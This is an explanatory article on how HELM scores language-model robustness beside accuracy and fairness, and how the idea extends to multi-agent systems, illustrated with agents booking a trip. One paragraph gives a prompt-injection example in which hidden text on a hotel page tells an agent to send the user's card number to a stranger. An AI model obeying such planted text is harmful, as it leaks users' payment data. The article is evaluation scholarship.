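# Robustness in HELM and in the Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Systems

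## HELM, agents and multi-agent systems: what the terms mean

Robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps performing well when its inputs or working conditions change. A language model lacks robustness if it answers a question correctly but gets it wrong once someone adds a typo. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a benchmark that scored robustness alongside accuracy and five other properties. HELM tested language models one at a time, sending each a piece of text and grading the reply. Since then, developers have begun to build multi-agent systems, in which several language models hand work to one another and act on the world through software. Robustness is harder to define for these systems because a disturbance may come from a broken tool or another agent's mistake as well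 as from the user.

### What HELM set out to do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Scores can be compared if everyone runs their model on the same tasks under the same conditions, which mostly did not happen before HELM. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) found that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's own list of core tests. The original papers on Google's T5 and Anthropic's Anthropic-LM had no datasets in common. Even when two laboratories used the same dataset, one might have trained its model on the task first while the other only prompted its model. Prompting details alone could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%.

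The Stanford group therefore ran 30 models from 12 organizations on the same tasks with the same prompts, each with five worked examples before the real question. This took 4,939 runs and about 12 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and it raised the coverage from 17.9% to 96.0%.

The basic unit of HELM is the scenario, a use case that consists of a task, a domain (what kind of text, by whom, from when) and a language. In practice, a scenario is a list of test items, each with an input and one or more reference answers. In one item from an anatomy exam, the input is a question about which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the reference answer is "homeostasis". HELM has 16 core scenarios, all in English. Nine cover question answering, two cover information retrieval and two cover summarization; sentiment analysis, toxicity detection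 and miscellaneous text classification have one each. The designers acknowledged such gaps in coverage, and *Language Models are Changing AI*, by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, also lists copywriting and any measure of how people and models interact as missing from the first version.

For every core scenario the group tried to compute seven kinds of metric:

| Metric | What it measures | Core scenarios with a score (of 16) |
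|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often, or how closely, the output matches the reference | 16 |
| Calibration | Whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right | 14 |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when the input text changes, for example through typos | 14 |
| Fairness | Whether accuracy holds up when, for example, the dialect changes | 14 |
| Bias | Whether generated text favours or stereotypes demographic groups | 12 |
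| Toxicity | How often generated text is toxic | 12 |
| Efficiency | How much time and computation the model needs | 16 |

Sixteen scenarios and seven metrics make 112 possible pairs, and HELM measured 87.5% of them, a total of 98 in the last column. Most of the 14 gaps are pairs that make no sense, such as measuring toxicity when a model only picks an answer from a list and generates no text that could be toxic. Robustness, however, was not measured on the two summarization scenarios because Liang and colleagues doubted that changing the input would give a valid measurement of long, free-form output. The same doubt is relevant to agents, which also tend to produce such output.

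### Robustness as a first-class axis

Most earlier benchmarks had one main metric, usually accuracy. Researchers who cared about another property built a separate dataset for it, such as RealToxicityPrompts for toxic output. Liang and colleagues objected that this made every property except accuracy "second-class". They measured all seven properties on the same scenarios, in the contexts where they expected people to use the models.

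HELM measures robustness by altering the same questions it uses to measure accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% on ordinary questions about news articles and 60% on a separate set of misspelled questions about films. The 20-point difference might come from the spelling, or the film questions might be harder. If the tester misspells the news questions instead, only the spelling has changed, and the difference measures robustness. The HELM paper includes a sample score sheet for the anatomy exam, with 0.571 for plain accuracy, 0.551 for accuracy under robustness changes and 0.524 for accuracy under fairness changes. The robustness changes therefore lowered accuracy by 0.020 and the fairness changes by 0.047. A reader choosing between two models can also use these scores to see whether the more accurate one is less robust.

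HELM scores robustness as a property of a model on its own, because of how Liang and colleagues chose these seven properties. They started from about thirty properties that AI conferences treat as research topics and kept, with small exceptions, those they could measure by sending the model text and reading the text it returns, with no knowledge of its inner workings or the system around it. They kept robustness but excluded reliability and security, which they thought a tester could judge only with knowledge of the broader system.

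### From a model to an agent

In the simplest sense, an agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a goal, whereas a HELM test item ends once the model has replied. Software sends the model the goal and a list of available tools. The model's output names an action, such as a flight search. The software runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Memory is whatever the software carries over from one turn to the next. The loop stops when the model's output marks the task as finished or when the software reaches a limit on steps. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

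"Agent" has no agreed definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products and sets conditions for inclusion instead of choosing a definition. A product had to work with little human oversight and pursue high-level goals, which was taken to mean making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things in its environment and handle vague instructions. The ability to change things most sharply separates an agent from the models in HELM. An agent that gets a flight time wrong may buy a ticket based on the mistake, rather than only giving a wrong answer as a model in HELM would.

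### Three agents book a trip

For example, a user might ask for a flight and hotel for a trip from Paris to Lisbon from 3 to 6 March, for under 600 euros in total. Three agents handle the request.

- The planner turns the request into steps (find a return flight, find a hotel for three nights, stay under 600 euros) and sends them to the worker.
- The worker has the search and booking tools. It reserves a flight and a room and sends the details to the checker.
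- The checker compares the reservation with the user's original request. It either releases the payment or sends the reservation back to the planner with a note on what is wrong.

This is a multi-agent system. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) (the taxonomy) defines it as several agents that coordinate and communicate to accomplish a common goal. That definition fits the trip well, but it fits less well if the worker must negotiate the room price with an agent that the hotel runs, because their goals in the negotiation conflict. Both cases fit a wider definition, in which a multi-agent system is two or more agents whose messages or actions affect one another.

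*RADAR* (2026), a paper on designing communication between agents, describes the system more formally as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is an agent with four parts: a base model, a role, a state (what it has accumulated so far) and a set of tools. The planner, the worker and the checker could all run on the same base model and differ only in the other three parts. An agent's standing instructions contain its role and state. The rest of its prompt contains the task, any outside information the system has retrieved and other agents' responses.

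That last ingredient has no counterpart in a HELM scenario, where the test designers control the whole input. In the trip example, the planner writes part of what the worker reads. If the planner wrongly gives the return date as 5 March, the worker receives a clear instruction with no typos and may follow it without making any mistake of its own.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four typical structures, following an earlier classification by Guo and colleagues, and any of them could be used to plan the trip. In a layered structure, the work moves down through levels, from planner to worker to checker. In a centralized structure, the planner exchanges messages with the worker and the checker, which never message each other directly. In a decentralized structure, any agent can message any other.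 With a shared message pool, all three agents post to a common board and read from it. The structure affects which agents could catch the wrong date. A checker can notice the error if it reads the user's request, but not if it sees only the planner's instructions, because the reservation matches them.

A topology can also change while the system runs. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* describes fully dynamic systems, in which the roles, relationships and number of agents may all change. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* notes that most research on topology so far has aimed to improve task performance and lower cost.

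In the third-quarter 2026 round of its US survey, KPMG (2026) found that 25% of organizations had deployed multi-agent systems, up from 6% across the previous two quarters. The survey series covers large companies; the second-quarter round (KPMG, 2026) included 204 leaders at firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. Other counts are lower. Only about 15% of 501 leaders in a Deloitte survey reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, according to Inc. Russia. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that a "small minority" of firms have agents in meaningful production, and that even fewer have scaled multi-agent systems.

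### Robustness and its neighbours

Robustness, consistency, reliability, resilience and security all describe a system that its users can count on, but authors distinguish between these terms in different ways. The trip example helps show the differences.

Suppose the three agents book the Lisbon trip correctly. **Robustness** is whether they still do so after something changes, for example if the user phrases the request differently, the airline's site returns dates in another format, or the hotel search times out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which was inspired by HELM, counts all three as robustness and scores them separately, as changes to prompts, changes to the environment, and faults. HELM's own changes to the input text correspond roughly to the prompt changes.

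**Consistency** is how similar an agent's results are when a user submits the same request repeatedly under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues take the success rate p for each task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. Nine successes in ten runs give a score of 0.64. Five give 0, the lowest possible score, because the outcome is then as unpredictable as a coin toss. Ten successes and zero successes both give 1, so an agent that books the wrong trip every time counts as perfectly consistent. The paper also compares the order of actions and the cost across runs, since two runs can reach the same booking in very different ways.

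**Reliability** is the broadest term and probably the least settled. Pan and colleagues follow a 1990 definition from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, under which reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a given period in a given environment. Rabanser and colleagues use it as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do). They intend it to be independent of ability, so a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits. The agents that always book the wrong trip would have no reliability under the IEEE definition but a perfect score on one component of Rabanser and colleagues' measure.

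**Resilience** most usefully means how well a system keeps or regains its performance after part of it fails. If the checker crashes halfway through, resilient agents might restart it, or hold the payment until a person has looked at it. But *ResMAS* (2026), which studies multi-agent systems, defines resilience as the ability to maintain function under perturbations, which is close to what Rabanser and colleagues call robustness. They in turn describe their fault score as a measure of "resilience to infrastructure failures". Because papers use these terms differently, a reader comparing their results has to look at what the researchers actually changed or broke.

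**Security** also considers an opponent who changes the input to make the system fail and can keep trying until it does. In an attack called prompt injection, a hotel's web page might contain hidden text that instructs any visiting agent to send the user's card number to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues mention prompt injection when they discuss robustness, but they leave adversarial attacks out of their tests. Liang and colleagues also left them out of HELM, because finding the most damaging input for each model would have taken too many queries. The Lisbon agents could therefore earn a high robustness score by either method and still give away the card number.

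## How HELM measures robustness beside accuracy and fairness

HELM scores models only on what a tester can judge by sending them text and reading their replies. This is called black-box access. Liang and colleagues had little more access than this to most of the models they tested, since only ten of the 30 were open.

### Choosing what to score

The group sorted its 32 candidate properties by what a tester would need in order to measure each one.

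| What the tester needs | Properties |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the developer made the model | Privacy, causality, training efficiency and six others |
| A model with a particular structure | Explainability, credibility |
| A view of the model's inner workings | Interpretability |
| Knowledge of the broader system | Reliability, security, maintainability, transparency |
| Knowledge of the social context | Accountability, legality, trustworthiness and six others |
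| Black-box access only | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, inference efficiency |

The group kept the last row. They also measured training efficiency and environmental impact for models whose developers had published enough information, and they touched on legality and credibility through separate tests of copyright and disinformation.

HELM measures robustness because a tester can add a typo to a question without knowing anything about the software around the model. It leaves out security, which depends on that software. An airline's chatbot, for example, is secure only if the surrounding software keeps one customer from reading another's bookings, and a tester cannot check that by exchanging text with the model. HELM thus selects properties by whether they can be tested through the model alone, not by their importance. This makes sense for comparing models,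 but it limits HELM's robustness score to disturbances in the text of a question.

Liang and colleagues also preferred measurements that would work on almost any scenario, which explains many of the choices described below. A program can misspell words in an anatomy question as easily as in a film review, but a person would have to rewrite each one by hand to change its meaning.

### Accuracy and calibration

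In HELM, "accuracy" means whatever basic score suits the scenario. On the anatomy exam, a model gets 1 for a reply that exactly matches the correct answer and 0 for any other. On questions about books and film scripts, it gets partial credit for the words its reply shares with the reference answer. In one of the two search scenarios, the score is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage in the model's ranking, so third place earns one third. HELM averages these scores over all the test items to get the clean score, which is the score with no changes to the input.

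Liang and colleagues note that an average can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 comments as toxic or not toxic. It is right on 85% of the 900 comments in standard English but on only 45% of the 100 in another dialect. Its overall accuracy is 81%, which looks fine unless the two groups are reported separately.

Calibration uses the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic with a probability of 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. HELM sorts the answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size and compares the model's average confidence in each group with the share it got right. Good calibration can make an inaccurate model more useful, because a system can pass the uncertain cases to a person. HELM's robustness score doesn't account for confidence, so a wrong answer caused by a typo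 counts as a failure however unsure the model was.

### The worst-case score

Robustness starts from the same basic score as accuracy. For each test item, the tester prepares several versions, such as one with typos and one in lower case. The model answers all of them. HELM keeps only the lowest score for each item and then averages these lowest scores over the items. In symbols, the two measures are:

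Accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ m(model(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its correct answer and m is the basic score for a reply. Each Tⱼ is a transformation, a rule for changing an item. The second formula gives the worst-case score.

The set of transformations always includes one that leaves the item unchanged, so a model cannot score higher on robustness than on accuracy. If it gets the original item wrong, its lowest score across the versions is 0, even if it answers the misspelled version correctly.

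An invented test with five questions shows how this works. A model answers each question in three versions, and 1 marks a correct answer.

| Version | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| With typos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| In lower case | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lowest of the three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The model's accuracy is 0.8 with and without the typos, because they make it miss Q4 but happen to help it answer Q5. Under worst-case scoring, it loses credit for Q4 and gains none for Q5, because a question counts only if the model answers all three versions correctly. It does so only for Q1 and Q2, so its score is 0.4, lower than its accuracy on any single version.

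The three accuracies alone do not determine the worst-case score of 0.4. The model made four mistakes in total. If they had fallen on four different questions, the score would have been 0.2, and if they had overlapped as much as possible, it would have been 0.6. A benchmark that publishes only the average for each kind of change therefore doesn't show how many questions the model gets right however they are typed, which a user may want to know.

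The procedure is the same with partial credit. If a model scores 0.9 on the original question and 0.5 on the misspelled one, the item contributes the lower score, 0.5.

The worst-case score depends on ability as well as stability. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on clean questions and 0.7 in the worst case, while model B scores 0.6 on both. HELM's formula ranks A as more robust, although A loses 20 points and B loses none. That ranking is right for a user who wants correct answers to messy questions. Retained performance, the perturbed score divided by the clean score, is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much the messiness matters. It is 0.78 for A and 1 for B. Rabanser and colleagues are closer to the researcher's question when they define reliability as independent of ability. In HELM, a model's robustness score cannot exceed its accuracy, so the two scores should rise together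 across models to some extent, whatever the models are like.

The worst-case score also depends on how many transformations the tester includes, because adding a version of an item can lower the item's minimum score but never raise it. If each of the five questions above had a fourth version that the model always got wrong, the model's worst-case score would fall to 0 without any change in the model. Worst-case scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if both used the same transformations.

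Chance can distort the minimum too. In HELM's anatomy example, the testers set the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. At higher settings, a model might get the second version of a question wrong by chance rather than because of a typo, and both errors would get the same score.

### Invariance: changes that should not matter

HELM applies the formula to two kinds of change. The first tests invariance, or whether the answer stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not. Liang and colleagues wanted mild, natural changes, like those people make when typing in a hurry. They took most of their methods from NL-Augmenter, an open collection of programs for altering text.

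The paper describes five basic changes: lower case, contractions ("I am" to "I'm"), expansions (the reverse), common misspellings and extra spaces. In the core runs, HELM did not score these separately. It combined four of them into one recipe and applied the steps in this order:

1. Put the whole item in lower case, so that "Hello" becomes "hello".
2. Contract phrases where possible, so that "it is" becomes "it's".
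3. Try to misspell each word with a probability of 0.1, so that "the" may become "teh".
4. Replace each space with one to three spaces, at random.

The misspellings come from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, which maps wrong spellings to right ones, so the designers reversed it. Many words aren't on the list and are never misspelled, which keeps the actual rate below one word in ten. The anatomy question from the previous section has 14 words, so it gets at most 1.4 misspellings on average. The result might begin "which of teh following terms describes", with uneven gaps between the words.

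The core runs used a single combined change, so the minimum score for each item is taken over the original and one altered version. For questions marked right or wrong, the robustness score is therefore the share that the model answers correctly in both versions. In the sample scores for the anatomy exam, the fall from 0.571 for accuracy to 0.551 for robustness means that the model answered about two questions in every hundred correctly as written but incorrectly after the change.

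The combined change saves money because scoring the four steps separately would take five versions of every item, including the original, instead of two, and HELM's evaluation already needed over 17 million queries. But if a model loses ten points, a reader cannot tell whether the spelling, the capitals or the spaces caused the loss. To fix the problem, a developer would have to run the steps one at a time.

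HELM's software documentation describes nearly the same recipe. Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, a page by the research center that released HELM, calls it "MildMix" and says its designers chose the changes to be "reasonable". The one difference is that the software replaces a space with zero to three spaces, rather than the paper's one to three, so it may run two words together. Splitting "hithere" back into two words is a different problem from ignoring a wide gap, so anyone who reruns the test should check which version they have. The recipe is unlikely to change much, since Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new features after June 1, 2026.

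Whether these changes preserve meaning is a matter of judgement. Lower case turns "US" into "us", which could matter in a question about trade, though most questions probably keep their meaning. A riskier change in the software replaces words with synonyms. In the documentation's own example, "This was a good movie, would watch again" becomes "This was a dependable movie, would determine again". A model that gave a different answer to the second sentence would not obviously be wrong. The English recipe leaves synonyms out, but Stanford CRFM includes them in a separate recipe for Chinese text, where the software attempts replacements with a probability of 0.3. The Chinese recipe also has its own kind of typo, which swaps characters or words for others that sound similar, so a sentence about buying a new mobile phone can turn into one about buying a new "collect". The robustness scores for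 the two languages therefore come from quite different tests.

Invariance tests cover 14 of the core scenarios but not the two on summarization, because Liang and colleagues could not find a uniform rule for how the reference answer should change with the input. If a news article misspells a name, for example, it is unclear whether a good summary should copy the misspelling or correct it. HELM scores summaries by counting the pairs of neighbouring words they share with a reference summary, so a summary that copied the misspelling would lose points even if it reported the news accurately. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a misspelling does not change which option is right. HELM also leaves invariance tests out of language modelling, which measures how well a model predicts a given text, because it is again unclear how the reference should change.

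### Equivariance: changes that should matter

A model could pass every invariance test by ignoring the question. If it answers "no" to every yes-or-no question, and "no" is correct half the time, its clean score is 0.5. Typos don't change its answers, so its worst-case score is also 0.5, and it appears perfectly stable.

HELM's second kind of change catches this by testing equivariance, which means that the answer changes as it should when the meaning of the input changes. The tests use contrast sets, which are existing test items edited so that the correct answer changes. Gardner and colleagues published them in 2020, and the creators of the original datasets wrote the edits. Stanford CRFM gives an example from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The passage is about the film *The Fate of the Furious* and mentions plans for later films. The edit changes the question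 from whether the film is the last movie to whether it is the first of multiple movies, so the correct answer changes from no to yes.

Under the formula, the model must now answer each version correctly, and the correct answers differ. A model that always answers "no" gets the original question right and the edited one wrong. Its lowest score is 0 for this pair and every other pair of this kind, so it no longer appears stable.

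The other contrast set comes from IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the model has to label as positive or negative. One reviewer complains that all of a director's effort adds up "to so very little". In the edited version, the effort has "come to fruition" and the gags are hilarious. Much of the wording stays the same, including the opening phrase about the director's ambition. A model that classifies the review by its subject or general style will probably give both versions the same label and get one wrong.

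BoolQ and IMDB are the only core scenarios with equivariance tests. A program can misspell a word without understanding the sentence, but no general program could reliably change a sentence's meaning and supply the new correct answer. Liang and colleagues therefore relied on existing contrast sets written by other people. They chose IMDB as their sentiment scenario partly because it had a contrast set, and they dropped the BoolQ edits that left the answer unchanged.

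On 12 of the 14 scenarios, HELM's robustness scores can show whether a model copes with untidy typing, but not whether it changes its answer when a small edit reverses the correct one. Failing to change the answer can be worse for a user than mishandling untidy typing. For example, someone who asks which medicines are safe with alcohol, and then which are unsafe, needs two different answers.

### Fairness with the same formula

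HELM's first measure of fairness, counterfactual fairness, also involves altering test items. The tester changes words linked to a social group, rather than adding typos, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. These changes alter either the speaker's dialect or the race or gender of the people mentioned in the text.

For dialect, the software replaces words of Standard American English with African American English equivalents from a word list. For gender, it replaces pronouns and gendered terms such as "grandfather". It can also swap first names by race or gender, and last names by race. Where necessary, it makes the same change in the reference answer, such as "he" to "she", so that a model does not lose points for following the new text.

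HELM reports both accuracy on the altered items and the worst-case score, and the two can lead to different conclusions. For example, a model might get Q1 to Q4 of five questions right in standard English, and Q1, Q2, Q3 and Q5 right after the dialect change. Its accuracy is 0.8 on both versions, so neither group of speakers gets worse answers on average. But it gets only three questions right in both versions, so its worst-case fairness score is 0.6. A low worst-case score may therefore mean that a model is erratic when words change, rather than that it disadvantages a particular group. Accuracy on the altered items helps distinguish the two cases.

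The substitutions are also crude, as the designers acknowledge. African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, but a word list covers only the vocabulary. Swapping pronouns can change who a sentence is about. If "Tom told Anna that he was late" becomes "Tom told Anna that she was late", the late person is most naturally Anna instead of Tom. Liang and colleagues encouraged later researchers to handle such references properly. The lists of names rely on US statistics, which change over time, and they deal poorly with people who take a new last name when they marry.

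The software makes nearly every substitution it can, more than a real speaker would. Liang and colleagues expected this to overstate the gaps between groups, which they preferred to understating them. It is unclear whether they succeeded, because leaving out grammatical differences may hide part of the gaps.

Altered items are limited because they remain one group's text apart from the substituted words, whereas real groups may also write about different subjects and ask different questions. HELM's second measure, performance disparities, therefore uses separate sets of items that already have group labels. CivilComments, the toxicity scenario, labels comments that mention men, women, Christians, Muslims and several other groups. HELM computes the accuracy for each group and leaves the reader to compare the results. Liang and colleagues decided against combining them into one fairness number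 because they thought the right way to do so would depend on the use.

In the example of the 1,000 comments, this comparison would show that the 81% average combines scores of 85% and 45%. It would not show why the scores differ, because the comments in the second group might be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to dialect. Altering items avoids that problem by keeping the rest of the text fixed, but the altered text only imitates the second group's writing. Most scenarios have no group labels, so in practice HELM measures fairness mainly through alterations.

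For a separate test, HELM uses tweets labelled as African American or white. These labels can be uncertain because the dataset's creators inferred them instead of asking the writers. They estimated each writer's group from the population of the neighbourhood where the tweet was sent and the words it contained, and kept the tweets for which the estimated probability exceeded 80%.

### What the robustness score leaves out

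Liang and colleagues call what they measure local robustness because every altered item stays close to an original. They name several other kinds of robustness that they considered important but did not measure.

One kind of robustness concerns distribution shift, a change in the whole body of inputs. A model might learn mostly from formal news reports and then be given text messages, or the mix of people who use it might change. To measure the effect, a tester needs items labeled by source or group and must know what was in the model's training data. Most scenarios lack these labels, and many developers do not disclose their training data.

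HELM also leaves out adversarial attacks, which would have taken too many queries. Its "worst case" is the worse of two versions, the original and one altered by a recipe that does not depend on the model's replies. An attacker can use each reply to adjust the next attempt. Even if each of the 14 words in the anatomy question had only one possible misspelling, there would be 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to choose which words to misspell. An attacker can search these possibilities for one that makes the model fail, whereas HELM's core recipe only samples from them.

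HELM also leaves out interactive red teaming, in which people talk to a model and try to draw out failures. The HELM team thought this was very relevant but difficult to do at their scale. Testers can spot a weakness in one reply and build the next question around it, which isn't possible with a fixed list of changes. But their time is expensive, and two testers may find different failures in the same model.

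The robustness score covers changes to the test item but not to the prompt around it. HELM varies the prompt's format and the choice and number of worked examples, but it reports those results in a separate analysis. A model can therefore have a high robustness score even if its accuracy depends heavily on which five examples come before the question.

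## What HELM's robustness scores showed, and what later HELM versions kept

In HELM's 2022 results, the models that scored highest on accuracy usually scored highest on robustness too. For each scenario, Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of metrics across the models. A correlation of 1 means that two scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Accuracy, robustness and fairness had extremely strong correlations with one another on every scenario.

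OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did best on all three metrics, and Anthropic-LM v4-s3 was in the top three on each. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, they were the only models tested that had been trained further to follow instructions. On the nine question-answering scenarios, models typically lost 5 to 10 points when HELM applied its robustness or fairness changes. Losses could be smaller on easier tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, where text-davinci-002 lost less than one point.

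### Where the pattern broke

Some models' scores fell far more than those of similarly accurate models. The table shows several cases that Liang and colleagues reported, with retained performance (worst-case score divided by clean score) calculated from their figures. The first five rows involve untidy typing, and the last three use contrast sets, which are items that a person has edited to change the correct answer.

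| Model | Scenario | Clean score (%) | Worst-case score (%) | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNLG v2 (Microsoft and Nvidia) | NarrativeQA, questions about books and film scripts | 72.6 | 38.9 | 0.54 |
| OPT (Meta) | CivilComments, comments that mention Black people | 51.3 | 8.8 | 0.17 |
| OPT (Meta) | CivilComments, comments that mention white people | 50.8 | 24.3 | 0.48 |
| Cohere xlarge | MS MARCO, ranking search results | 33.1 | 25.3 | 0.76 |
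| GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | IMDB, film reviews | 94.8 | 91.2 | 0.96 |
| GLM (Tsinghua University) | IMDB contrast set | 95.6 | 86.9 | 0.91 |
| babbage (OpenAI) | IMDB contrast set | 52 | 8.6 | 0.17 |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | BoolQ contrast set, yes-or-no questions | 55 | 3.6 | 0.07 |

The most striking drop was in TNLG v2, the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, which lost almost half its score. This is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that they saw no especially large drops among the most accurate models in question answering. HELM applied its changes together, so we can't tell from the score which of them caused the drop.

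OPT's clean accuracy on CivilComments was close to chance, whichever group the comments mentioned. Random guessing would get about 50% of comments right as written and 25% right in both versions. OPT's worst-case accuracy on comments mentioning white people was 24.3%, close to that 25%. On comments mentioning Black people it was only 8.8%, which means that the changes reversed most of OPT's correct answers. The gap between the two groups was half a point in clean accuracy but more than 15 points in worst-case accuracy.

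GPT-J and babbage probably failed for the simpler reason that they mostly gave the same answer regardless of the input. A model that always gives the same answer could score about 50% on the original items and 0% in the worst case, which is close to these two models' scores.

GPT-NeoX's drop was less serious than its ranking suggests. It was the second most accurate model on film reviews and fell out of the top ten on robustness, but it lost only 3.6 points. Many models scored around 95% on this task, so a small loss moved it down several places.

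The overall rankings also differed between metrics. Liang and colleagues based these rankings on how often each model beat the others across all the scenarios. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience project, ranked considerably higher on robustness and fairness than on accuracy. OPT and GLM roughly swapped places, with OPT ahead on accuracy and GLM ahead on robustness.

### Whether the robustness score is redundant

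One objection to measuring robustness is that it is expensive and mostly repeats the information in accuracy scores. If testers can predict robustness from accuracy, the money might be better spent on new scenarios. The objection has some merit, since the cases above are a handful out of roughly 400 model-scenario combinations.

However, Liang and colleagues thought the correlation partly reflected how they had chosen to measure robustness. They also noted that it agreed with earlier research on a different kind of robustness, in which Miller and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. So the correlation is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of HELM's formula.

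The formula does contribute to the correlation, though, because a worst-case score can never exceed the clean score from the same set of versions. Robustness is capped at 20% for a model with 20% accuracy and at 90% for a model with 90% accuracy. This produces a correlation even if the models differ randomly in how well they cope with typos.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Each model's clean score is drawn at random from the range in the first column, and its worst-case score is a random share of that clean score, drawn from the range in the second. The third column shows the resulting correlation between clean and worst-case scores across a large number of models.

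| Clean scores | Share retained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0.65 |
| 0% to 100% | 80% to 100% | 0.99 |
| 85% to 95% | 80% to 100% | 0.45 |

In the first row, the share of its score that a model retains is unrelated to its accuracy, and the correlation is still 0.65. In the second row, typos lower each model's score by between zero and a fifth, and the correlation is almost perfect. The third row keeps the same losses but compares only models of similar accuracy. The correlation drops to 0.45, so accuracy is a poor predictor of which model handles typos best.

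HELM's 2022 models were much more like the second row than the third. They ranged from 350 million to 530 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and their accuracy varied widely on many scenarios. But a company choosing a model is usually comparing a few good ones, which is closer to the third row. A strong correlation across all 30 models is weak evidence of whether robustness scores would help with that choice.

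Correlation also ignores the size of the loss. If every model lost exactly half its score under typos, the correlation would be 1, but the loss would still matter a great deal to anyone planning to use one of the models. Similarly, Stanford CRFM reports that its 2025 leaderboard for long documents ranked models much as its general leaderboard did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the long-document leaderboard also showed that the best model scored only 0.256 on one computationally simple task, finding a particular reply in a long conversation.

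The objection therefore seems right about rough rankings, because a tester who only wants to separate strong models from weak ones can save money by measuring accuracy alone. But it seems wrong about most decisions that depend on robustness. For example, a tester who wants to know whether TNLG v2 can handle hastily typed questions has to measure robustness too.

### Whether the score measures robustness

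Even a useful score may not measure what its name suggests. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that common ways of testing AI are inadequate because they report how well a system did on a test but leave unclear what it can do. He calls this performance-oriented evaluation, as opposed to capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to infer the abilities that produced the result.

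Burden gives the example of a system that solves mazes. The result of a performance-oriented test might be that it solved 80% of them. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the mazes were, and it would change if the tester added easier ones. A capability-oriented test might measure the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which should stay the same whatever mix of mazes the tester uses. Burden prefers capability-oriented tests because he thinks the point of evaluation is to predict how a system will behave once people use it.

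By this standard, HELM's robustness score is performance-oriented, because it depends on how hard the questions are and how many typos HELM adds. It doesn't measure how many misspellings a model can tolerate, which might be more useful to someone whose customers make many typos. Burden also asks whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure, and whether its results hold outside the test.

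In HELM's results, the model GLM lost only 1.7 points on film reviews when typos and similar changes were added, but 8.7 points on the contrast set for the same task. Liang and colleagues concluded that tests using only automatic changes, as HELM's did on most scenarios, may underestimate problems with robustness.

Changes to the prompt could matter more than either. On one question-answering scenario, a prompt format that gave Anthropic-LM an accuracy of 67.3% caused BLOOM to fall from around 60% to 8.5%. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the result of a comparison depended on how the testers presented the answer options:

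| Model | Each option scored separately, with calibration | All options listed together |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 58.6% | 30.9% |
| Anthropic-LM | 55.8% | 69.6% |

OPT is slightly ahead in the first column and almost 40 points behind in the second. The robustness score reflects none of this variation, although in practice people choose different prompt formats as well as make typos.

HELM's designers could reply that a benchmark has to report something comparable across many models, and that they published every prompt and response for others to analyse. Researchers have since used HELM results to estimate something closer to a capability. Stanford CRFM described the method in a 2025 post on cheaper evaluation. It uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty.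 Calling these θ and b, the standard formula is:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The researchers estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 183 models on over 78,000 questions from five HELM leaderboards. They used these estimates to predict whether each model would answer held-out questions correctly. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher predicted probability of being correct about 83% of the time.

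The Rasch model could also make robustness results easier to interpret. Suppose typos make every question harder by 0.5 on the scale of θ and b. A model whose ability is 1 above the original difficulty would fall from 73% to 62% accuracy, while one whose ability is 3 above it would fall from 95% to 92%. The typos add the same difficulty for both models, but the stronger one loses fewer points because its ability is further above the difficulty of the questions. Comparing the raw losses would therefore make it look less sensitive to typos than the weaker model.

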